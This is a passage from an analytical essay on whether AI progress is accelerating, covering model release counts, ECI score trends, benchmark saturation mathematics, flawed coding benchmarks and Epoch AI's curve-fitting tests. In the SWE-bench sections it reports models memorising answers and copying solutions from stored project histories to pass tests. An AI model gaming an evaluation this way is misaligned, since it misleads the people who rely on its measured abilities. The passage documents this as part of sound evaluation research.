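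The inclusion rule also leaves room for judgment. SwiftAlerts lists no Meta releases after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, with an ECI score of 152.6 when the record was 158.6. SwiftAlerts' list for Anthropic ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which looks like a point release, and apparently omits Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June with the highest ECI score of any model so far.

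SwiftAlerts acknowledges the test's main weakness: more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same pattern. It still finds the data consistent with "offline" self-improvement, in which a released model doesn't retrain itself but helps engineers build its successor. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way, so each release could help the next one arrive sooner. As further support, SwiftAlerts cites software that makes better use of Nvidia's chips, and the recent moves of two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. But this evidence fits rival explanations equally well, because cheaper training and stronger staff would let a company release more models even if people wrote all its code.

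### What different trackers count

Changing the rule for what counts as a release can change the trend as well as the total. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) followed flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies and counted a company's same-day launches as one release. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026), an automatically generated report, used a broader public list covering ten companies.

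| Tracker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 8 (from 14 March) | 12 | 24 | 23 (to 16 July) |
| Keenable | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 (to 31 July) |

Growth in releases rose from 50% in 2024 to 100% in 2025 in Segreto's data, but fell from 162% to 53% in Keenable's. The investor Tunguz found no trend in the monthly number of releases from major companies after November 2025.

An even broader rule can change which company has more releases. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* lists Gemini 4 Argon and its batch-processing version separately. Over 90 days in 2026, it gave OpenAI 6.7 releases a month and Anthropic 2.7, or about 80 and 32 a year, whereas SwiftAlerts counted five for OpenAI and six for Anthropic.

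Counting only releases that score higher than every earlier model avoids most arguments about variants, but the count then depends on the measure. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *245 posts tagged "llm-release"* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's running log of new models, reports that at launch Astra scored the same on a widely used index as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the index, had revised it, and Astra was six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place.

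Record-setting models also follow a different trend from releases in general. Keenable averaged the gaps between the last five models to take the lead on another index. This average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

### Why companies release more often

Flagship models come out more often partly because more companies are releasing them. Segreto found that the average gap between flagship releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, then 8 in the first half of 2026, and calls this largely a composition effect. If seven companies each release a model every 56 days, a new one appears every 8 days on average.

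New entrants explain less of the recent speedup in releases than Segreto suggests. Between 2024 and 2026, the industry's average gap between releases shrank by a factor of 3.6. Anthropic's shrank from 116 days to 29, a factor of four, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35, a factor of nearly three. Since the two companies sped up about as much as the industry did, part of the explanation must lie in what each company does.

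Companies sell each generation in several sizes. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, with ECI scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, none of which set a record. Segreto would count them as one release because they share a date, but companies often release a family's models on different dates. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Google's Gemini 4 family has included Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon. Willison noticed that when Google introduced Neon in November, its chart of the family left out Argon, which was about five weeks old.

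Companies have also replaced occasional flagship models with frequent point releases. OpenAI took nearly three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but less than nine months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with four numbered versions in between. Segreto argues that a company can make this switch only once, so the gaps between releases will halve again only if there is another cause, such as faster training or automated research. A company could split its updates further, but each would then contain less.

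Many new models are also meant to be cheaper rather than more capable. Willison records that Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, came out on the same day in November as Claude Fable 5.2, which cost 80 times as much to use. Cheaper models matter a lot to customers and can speed up research by letting a laboratory run more copies, but their release doesn't raise the highest level of AI capability.

Competition affects when companies release models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour later. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had also come out on the same day in February. This timing bunches releases together but doesn't necessarily raise the yearly total. Segreto thinks competition raises the total too, because a company that slows down soon loses customers to its rivals. Government limits on releases and pauses by the companies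 can lower the count while research continues.

A company can release models more often by spending more on staff and chips, without developing any single model faster. Suppose a company has one team that takes six months to develop a model, so it releases two models a year. If it hires a second team, doubles its chips and starts the second team's projects three months after the first's, it will release four models a year, but each will still take six months. Growth on this scale is realistic. Leading AI companies were hiring that fast up to 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

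### More frequent records, smaller steps

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which uses data from 1 September 2026, shows how often models set new records and by how much. The comparison below covers record-setting releases from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, onward and divides them at GPT-5.

| | o1-mini to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 |
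| End | 7 August 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| ECI score | 136.64 to 150.00 | 150.00 to 162.48 |
| Length | 329 days | 306 days |
| New records | 5 | 7 |
| Average gap | 66 days | 44 days |
| Average step | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Rate | 14.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |

Records came about 50% more often in the second period, but each improvement was about a third smaller, so the rate of progress hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the time between records would have concluded that progress had sped up by half.

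The result depends partly on the starting point. The step from o1-mini to o1 was 6.0 points, by far the largest of the twelve. If the first period starts at o1 instead, its four remaining steps average 1.8 points, the same average as in the second period. The rate then rises from 11.5 points a year in the first period to 14.9 in the second. However, o1 scored more than 1.5 points above the straight line that Epoch AI fits to all 13 models, so starting there makes the following months look slow. The other three end points lie within one point of the line, which rises by 14 points a year.

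Measurement error also makes these rates uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend roughly 3 points either way for the newest models, which is more than the average step. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so it may not be better than GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. An error of 3 points in Fable 5's score would change the second period's rate by about 3.6 points a year. The table therefore can't rule out a moderate change of pace in either direction, but it does show that a 50% rise in the frequency of records need not mean 50% faster progress.

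Most releases don't set a record. Epoch AI lists 20 more models in the 65 days after Claude Fable 5, up to 13 August 2026, or about one every three days. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6, which wasn't a new record.

In the autumn, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra an ECI score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but it did not take the lead from Astra. By 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues put Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days before, at 174. Epoch AI's trend line would have reached about 168 by then, and 174 is at the very top of its 90% range for the next record. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models topped the index later in November, but that neither met Epoch AI's standard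 for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

Scores from different months are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model when new results come in. Astra's score rose by three points between the two reports. Epoch AI had also adopted the statistical method from Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, which moved scores by about a point on average. The November scores alone still show a five-point step from Astra to Fable 5.2 in 67 days, the largest since o1. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is "just one data point".

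The rate of record-setting releases did not predict this jump. Fable 5.1, Astra and Fable 5.2 appear to have set records after Claude Fable 5. That is one every 51 days, slightly less often than in the ten months before, although the frontier was probably rising faster.

### How frequent releases can make a trend look steeper

A change in how often a company releases models can also distort a chart of capability. For example, a company's best internal model might start at 100 points and improve by a steady 12 points a year. The company might release its best model on the first day of years one and two, then every two months from the start of year three.

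| Year | Releases | Average best public score | Gain | Average with daily interpolation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | – | 106 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 112 | 12 | 118 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 129 | 17 | 130 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 141 | 12 | 142 | 12 |

If a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, its best public model lags six points behind on average with yearly releases, but only one point behind with a release every two months. If the company switches to the faster schedule in the third year, the public score rises by an extra five points that year, which looks like acceleration even though the company's research didn't speed up.

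Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this with daily interpolation. It draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes a value from that line for every day, instead of holding the frontier flat until the next record. In the example, this restores the steady 12 points a year.

Daily values also avoid a weighting problem. A line fitted to individual releases has no lag, but it weights every release equally, so a month with three records counts three times as much as a month with one. If progress is faster in the period with more records, the overall trend will look steeper than if every month counted equally. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including daily interpolation, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. Release frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the speed-up Epoch AI found around the arrival of reasoning models.

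Interpolation can't show progress since the latest record, because the line from that record can't be drawn until the next one arrives. It also doesn't correct for luck. If the scores of four equally capable models have independent random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about two points too high on average, and with eight models nearly three. More releases therefore raise the apparent frontier a little, even if no model is better than the rest. This probably doesn't explain the more frequent records after GPT-5, because Epoch AI lists about 65 new models in the first of the two periods above and only about 55 in the second.

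### Comparing companies

Segreto argues that the pace of model releases matters only when the gaps between releases shrink and the improvement per release holds steady. A company that meets both conditions is making faster progress, whatever the cause. To link the speed-up to AI's help, one would also want to see it at companies that use AI heavily in their own research but not at companies that use it less.

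Epoch AI's table allows a rough version of this comparison, using each company's own records, whether or not those records led the industry. For each company, the first period below runs from a record in September or October 2024 to its best model as of early August 2025. The second runs from that model to the company's latest record by 13 August 2026.

| Company | Average gap | Average step | Points per year |
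|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 96 days, then 51 | 3.4 points, then 3.0 | 12.9, then 21.4 |
| OpenAI | 82 days, then 52 | 3.3 points, then 2.3 | 14.8, then 16.5 |
| Google | 64 days, then 145 | 3.3 points, then 3.8 | 18.9, then 9.5 |

Anthropic comes close to meeting both conditions. The gaps between its releases nearly halved, its steps shrank only slightly, and its rate rose by two-thirds. Google slowed down. Anthropic's and Google's results both fit Mollick's argument. OpenAI's fit it less well, because its smaller steps cancelled most of the effect of releasing more often. These rates are rough, because each company has only three to six steps in each period and there are errors of a few points at either end.

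The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of comments that was still running in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the second speed-up, but nobody credited them for the first, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. Because each company sped up only once, and by a similar factor, nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

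OpenAI's figures favour this explanation. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should have had a second speed-up at about the same time, because its engineers were using Codex. But its rate rose only from 14.8 to 16.5 points a year, which is well within the error. However, Anthropic may have made better use of its agents, and the figures end before the high scores of Astra and Fable 5.2.

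The companies that Mollick saw as falling behind have since become harder to use for comparison. Willison noted that by October 2026 Meta was releasing a new model every month. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon. Google and Meta may have started relying on AI in their research as heavily as Anthropic and OpenAI do, or they may have decided to release smaller updates. The second explanation fits Neon, which was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon, a model Google had made generally available about a week earlier.

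## How quickly AI models reach the top of benchmarks

Benchmark scores can leap even when models improve at a constant pace, so fast saturation doesn't by itself show that progress is accelerating. Saturated benchmarks still look like better evidence of progress than frequent releases, because models have to do well on a test before it counts as saturated. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an essay from just after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, is typical of how people read such results. It notes that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and concludes that progress was continuing and "maybe even accelerating".

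### Why scores crawl, leap and flatten

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI explains the leap. It describes single questions as well as whole benchmarks, and *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) used item response theory in this way for AI tasks. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer follows the ECI's formula, written more briefly as

σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

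Here θ is the model's ability, and *b* and *a* are the question's difficulty and slope. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. It usually follows a similar S-shaped curve, which is flatter if the questions vary more in difficulty.

The table shows the best available model's progress on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. The best model's ability rises by a steady 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace on the ECI.

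| Years since launch | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 136 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 143 | 19.8% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 157 | 80.2% |
| 2.5 | 164 | 94.3% |
| 3 | 171 | 98.5% |

The score rises by 4 percentage points in the first six months, by 30 in the six months after it reaches 50%, and by 4 again in the last six. If β is the yearly gain in ability and *p* is the current score, the score rises at a rate of *a* × β × *p*(1 − *p*) per year. This is 13 percentage points a year when the score is 5%, and 70 when it is 50%. Someone who judged progress by the score alone would see a fivefold acceleration and then an equal slowdown, though ability rose steadily.

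A change of scale removes the distortion. The odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the formula above implies that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(θ − *b*).

If progress is steady, these log-odds rise linearly by *a* × β per year. Dividing a gain in log-odds by the slope gives the gain in ability, but for most benchmarks, at most a few research groups have estimated the slope.

Scores on real benchmarks can also stall in the middle. Suppose half of a test's questions have a difficulty of 140, the other half have a difficulty of 180, and each question has a slope of 0.3. As ability rises from 150 to 170, which takes 17 months at 14 points a year, the score rises only from 48% to 52%. It then rises quickly again as models start to solve the harder questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every question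 in 25 popular benchmarks and found that large gaps in difficulty are common. The paper also proved that if a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside a gap, the benchmark may not register the improvement, however many times the test is repeated.

### How long a benchmark lasts under steady progress

Call the ability at which a model saturates a benchmark *S*, and the ability of the best model at launch *F*. After *t* years of steady progress the best model has an ability of *F* + β*t*. The benchmark saturates when this equals *S*, so

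lifespan = (*S* − *F*)/β.

If the best model's score rises by 14 points a year, a test whose saturation level is 28 points above the current best score takes two years to saturate. At the same pace, a test whose saturation level is only 7 points above it takes six months.

A benchmark's saturation level, *S*, depends on its slope, *a*, as well as its difficulty, *b*. If a score of 95% counts as saturated, *S* = *b* + 2.94/*a*. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so WeirdML should take longer to saturate.

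Benchmark lifespans can shrink steadily without AI progress accelerating if test-makers keep writing questions of about the same difficulty. The four invented tests below all have a saturation level of 170.

| Launch | Best model at launch | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 142 | 24 months |
| July, year 1 | 149 | 18 months |
| January, year 2 | 156 | 12 months |
| July, year 2 | 163 | 6 months |

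All four benchmarks saturate in January of year 3. A journalist could truthfully write that benchmarks now last a quarter as long as they did 18 months earlier, and that four saturated in a single month. Something like this is plausible because test-makers need questions whose answers experts can agree on. As the best models approach those experts' level, test-makers have less room to write harder questions. A test on which every model scores zero is also of little use for comparing models, which discourages test-makers from writing very hard tests.

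The average lifespan of saturated benchmarks is also biased towards showing a recent speed-up, because it leaves out benchmarks that are still in use. Suppose test-makers launch three benchmarks every year, which last one, three and five years. By the end of 2026, all three from 2020 are saturated and their average lifespan is three years, but the only saturated one from 2025 lasted one year. The average appears to have fallen by two-thirds, even though new benchmarks last as long as before.

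The number of benchmarks that saturate each year follows from the same reasoning. In a year, the best model's ability rises by β points and passes every saturation level in that range. If there are *n* benchmarks per point of difficulty,

benchmarks saturated per year = β × *n*.

If saturation levels are two points apart, seven benchmarks saturate each year at the current pace. If test-makers produce twice as many benchmarks, 14 will saturate each year, even though the models will be improving no faster. Doubling β would also raise the count to 14.

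### What studies of benchmark lifespans have found

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, an online repository. Researchers created new language benchmarks much faster between 2015 and 2018, and in the following years many older ones stopped yielding new records. About half of all the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, which is too few to trace a lifespan.

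Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. They found 460 that grew continuously, 378 that soon came close to their highest value and then barely rose, and 241 that stayed flat for a long time before a sudden burst. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation and that progress is prone to unforeseen bursts, which they attributed partly to the limits of benchmarks and partly to real jumps in ability. All three shapes are parts of the S-shaped curve. If the best models start near the bottom of the curve when a test is launched, scores stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly. If they start near the middle, scores grow continuously, and if they start near the top, scores flatten early. Some of the bursts may therefore have come from steady progress in ability.

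Other bursts were probably real. Large gains on language tasks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, when language models improved on many tests at once. That is harder to explain by the shape of one test's curve.

The early plateaus are ambiguous too. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can stop rising because the test has no room left, because the technology has stalled, or because researchers have lost interest. Their method rescales each history to run from its own lowest score to its highest, so a test stuck at 40% has the same shape as one stuck at 99%. Missing results can also make a gradual climb look like a sudden jump. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all record-setting results, but they based this on only 14 such results in a sample of 365 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

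Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's expected error to get *R*. Their saturation index, e^(−*R*²), is close to 1 when the top models are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

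That total depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with *N* questions as if it had only √*N* questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. Their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.01. When the researchers tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

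The index also rises when companies catch up with one another. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which five models tie at 40% counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation. According to Stanford HAI, the gap between the top four companies' best models on a leaderboard of human votes shrank from about 97 points in its previous report to fewer than 25 in March 2026. A field in which four companies are level will have more tied benchmarks than one with a clear leader, even if the best models improve at the same pace in both.

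Akhtar and colleagues' data don't clearly show that benchmarks now saturate much sooner than they used to. They rated 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old as saturated, and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The share for old benchmarks is probably too low, because the study only included tests with reasonably current leaderboards and took many of them from companies' recent reports. Old tests that had saturated and dropped out of use were unlikely to qualify. This makes the high share for young benchmarks weaker evidence that benchmarks now saturate sooner. Finding out whether they do would require following all the tests launched in each year, including the forgotten ones.

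Researchers introduced MMLU-Pro in 2024 as a harder version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test that had lost much of its ability to separate models. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI's report, fifteen models scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, with only about four percentage points between them.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 very hard academic questions, the best score rose by 30 percentage points in a year to 38.3%. Stanford HAI gives this as its main example of AI outpacing its tests. The rise is about 1.9 in log-odds. If models' capability improved steadily by 14 points a year, their scores would rise by about this much on a test with a slope of 0.14 log-odds per point, which is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The rise is therefore about what we would expect if models had kept improving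 at their usual pace.

### Faulty questions and memorised answers

The calculations so far assume that a perfect model would score 100% and that a higher score means a more able model. Both assumptions fail on some of the most widely cited benchmarks. Stanford HAI warns of error rates of up to 42% in benchmark questions, but the chart behind that figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. The share among all questions could be much lower.

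SWE-bench Verified has had the closest scrutiny. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500 that seemed sound. A model gets a bug description and the program's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from the benchmark itself.

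OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that o3 could not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a hidden test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem, for example, required a function to have a name that the description never mentioned. Other problems had tests for features that the description left out.

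The 59.4% applies only to the hardest problems and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest are sound and no model can pass the faulty ones fairly, the highest score a model can fairly reach is about 84%. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 74.9% to 80.9% requires a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. With a ceiling of 84%, the same rise takes models from about 90% to 97% of the achievable score, a gain of about 1.25. That is three and a half times as large, and at a slope of 0.18 it would match six months of steady progress. Scores may therefore have levelled off because models had few fair problems left to solve, rather than because their coding ability was levelling off.

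Memorisation, by contrast, raises scores. The problems and their solutions come from public software projects, which companies use as training data. OpenAI tested what three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorised by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns about each task. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's model reproduced one fix in detail when given only the task's identification number.

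OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, but in at least one case the model's reasoning referred to release notes that described the missing requirement.

Memorisation makes the trend in benchmark scores too steep when each new model has seen more of the answers than the last. This is likely for a popular public benchmark, because people keep posting and discussing solutions online. If every model has seen the same share of the answers, all scores are somewhat too high and the benchmark saturates early, but memorisation does not make progress appear to accelerate.

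A change in the testing procedure can have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", Epoch AI improved the software through which models work on the problems in February 2026 and raised the limit on how much text they could process. The same models then scored significantly higher, so Epoch AI no longer shows the older results on its main chart. Comparisons over several years are rarely made this carefully. The essay reports a rise from 4.4% to 72% on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark did not exist at the start of that year, so the lower score must come from the original, unfiltered benchmark or from a later test of an old model.

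When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder alternative, SWE-Bench Pro, but it later retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score on the new test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is an increase of 2.6 in log-odds, while steady progress would predict about 2.0 over the same period even on a test as steep as ARC-AGI. Coding ability may have improved faster than general ability, or SWE-Bench Pro may be unusually steep.

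But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In a minority of these, the tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The other broken tasks were hard to pass fairly, and a model that failed all of them but passed everything else would score about 76%. The best models scored higher than that, so they must have passed some of these tasks by guessing the hidden requirements or finding the answers elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it first deletes the later part of each project's history and cuts off network access.

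Companies can also raise scores by training models on the kind of task in a test, without using any of its questions. Epoch AI notes that answers in programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically, so these subjects suit the trial-and-error training behind recent models. Automatic checking also makes benchmarks cheap to run, so the most-cited tests tend to be in the subjects where companies can train models most intensively. The skills models gain this way are real, and programming in particular matters for AI research. But if several coding tests saturate in quick succession, general ability may have risen much less than one would guess from the number of saturated tests.

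### A test that is still in mid-curve

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids several of these weaknesses. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to complete. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

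The rise shows a large gain in useful ability. An agent can't pass by matching one expected answer, as it can on many exams, and its work is compared with work that someone was willing to pay for. Going from one project in forty to two in five matters to clients and freelancers whether or not progress has accelerated. The benchmark is also closer than most to what Davidson wants to measure, the share of valuable cognitive work that AI could take over.

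We can't tell from the sixteenfold increase whether progress sped up. The score's log-odds rose by 3.3 in about a year. If ability rose at a steady 14 points a year, it would produce that increase on a test with a slope a little over 0.2, about the same as ARC-AGI's. If the slope is much lower, ability must have risen faster than 14 points a year, but nobody can calculate the slope from two scores. The starting log-odds are also uncertain, because at 2.5% a handful of projects makes a big difference to them.

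A third score hints at acceleration. Anthropic's table put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, at about 21%. Log-odds rose by roughly 2.8 a year from the launch of the index to Astra's release, then by about 5.3 a year from Astra to Fable 5.2, nearly twice as fast. But the second rate covers only 67 days and compares two companies' models. If another model was ahead of Astra in September, the earlier rate was higher and the later one lower. The index confirms that Fable 5.2 was a big improvement, but it doesn't add an independent date at which progress changed, because the same two models produced the unusually large step on the ECI in November.

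If the log-odds of the Remote Labor Index score keep rising at their average pace since October 2025, the score will reach about 94% in November 2027. It would then have gone from near zero to nearly saturated in about two years without any acceleration in the log-odds, so the next year of results will be easy to misread as a speedup. The score might also level off well below 94%, since evaluators can disagree about whether two pieces of work are equally good.

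### When a test falls earlier than its makers expected

Supporters of the argument from saturation can reply that these calculations leave out how surprising the speed of saturation is. Specialists build benchmarks and try to make them last. If models saturate a test in months when it was meant to last for years, its builders underestimated something, and when this happens repeatedly, progress seems to be faster than informed people expected. Akhtar and colleagues add that when a test is sound, saturation means that models have mastered the task, so it isn't merely a measurement problem.

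The reply is correct about mastery and about the underestimate, but it is less clear what the makers underestimated. If a test expected to last three years lasts nine months, models could have improved four times as fast as expected, or the test could equally have been only a quarter as far above them as its makers believed. Ho and colleagues found a reason to suspect the second error. Even their statistical method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores on a new test come from the flat bottom of the curve, where it is hard to tell how much ability a good score requires. Test-makers have the same problem when every model fails their test.

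Steady progress will also surprise people who extrapolate scores in a straight line. On the invented benchmark in the first table, the score rises by about 4 percentage points in the first six months. At that pace it would take more than ten further years to reach 95%, but it reaches 94% in two. Anyone who made the same forecast for each new benchmark would underestimate progress every time, and might well conclude that AI progress keeps speeding up.

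Unexpectedly early saturation is better evidence of acceleration when the forecaster has allowed for the curve and for the recent pace. Before reasoning models arrived, the best models gained about 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. In the summer of 2024, a careful test-maker who placed a saturation level 28 points above the best model would have expected the test to last more than four and a half years. At the new pace of 14 points a year, it would have lasted only two. The test-maker would have judged the difficulty correctly but underestimated the speed of progress, so the early saturation would have been a sign of real acceleration.

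The rise on SWE-bench that impressed the essay's author, from 4.4% to 72%, falls partly in this period. It is a gain of 4.0 in log-odds, or about 20 ECI points at a slope of 0.2. Epoch AI's scores for the best model of early 2024 and for o3 differ by about that much, which is well over three times the old yearly gain. The author was probably right that progress had sped up, but a reader needed the ECI or a similar measure to know that, because six points of ordinary progress would have produced the same rise on a test with a slope of 0.67.

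Test-makers could make early saturation more informative by publishing two numbers at launch: how far above the best models they think the saturation level lies, and how fast they assume models will improve. Once models reached that level, anyone could check the first number against the results. If it was accurate and models had still saturated the test early, the test-makers must have underestimated the pace of progress.

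## Direct tests for acceleration in AI capability

A direct test for acceleration takes estimates of capability at many dates and checks whether the growth rate has risen. Such tests show that AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. There are also signs of a second speed-up since late 2025, which is less certain but matters more for takeoff because by then AI could do a useful share of AI research.

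### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two measures it built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from the coding benchmark WeirdML. It put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling makes a straight line. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Pattern | Curves |
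|---|---|
| Steady progress | One straight line |
| A one-off change | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models; a line with at most one bend, at whatever date fits best |
| A rate that keeps rising | Five curves, from one that bends upward very gently to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, because it bends to fit random noise. Epoch AI therefore ranked the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the data before a cut-off date, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first cut-off was June 2024. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve ranked first.

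The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions of the data. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the best score for every day, and one of these used the daily interpolation that corrects for more frequent releases.

Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, and they showed a one-off jump in performance followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several curves with an ever-rising rate did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is much better at showing that progress sped up than whether it will keep speeding up. The separate lines also had an advantage, because Epoch AI already knew when reasoning models had arrived when it chose where to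 divide the data. The three results are not independent, since mathematics and programming weigh heavily in all of them.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general speed-up, but it fits Epoch AI's warning that the gains may be largest where a computer can check the answers.

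### A straight line since 2024

Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives rates of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Its trend lines also show the jump when the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line that day, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

Epoch AI describes the rise since then as linear. As a rough check, a line through the scores of the first six record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5, rises by 14 points a year. A line through the next seven, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, rises by 18, or by 17 if it starts at GPT-5. Many of the scores have errors of about three points, so this difference could be chance, but the unusually high scores of November 2026 also suggest acceleration.

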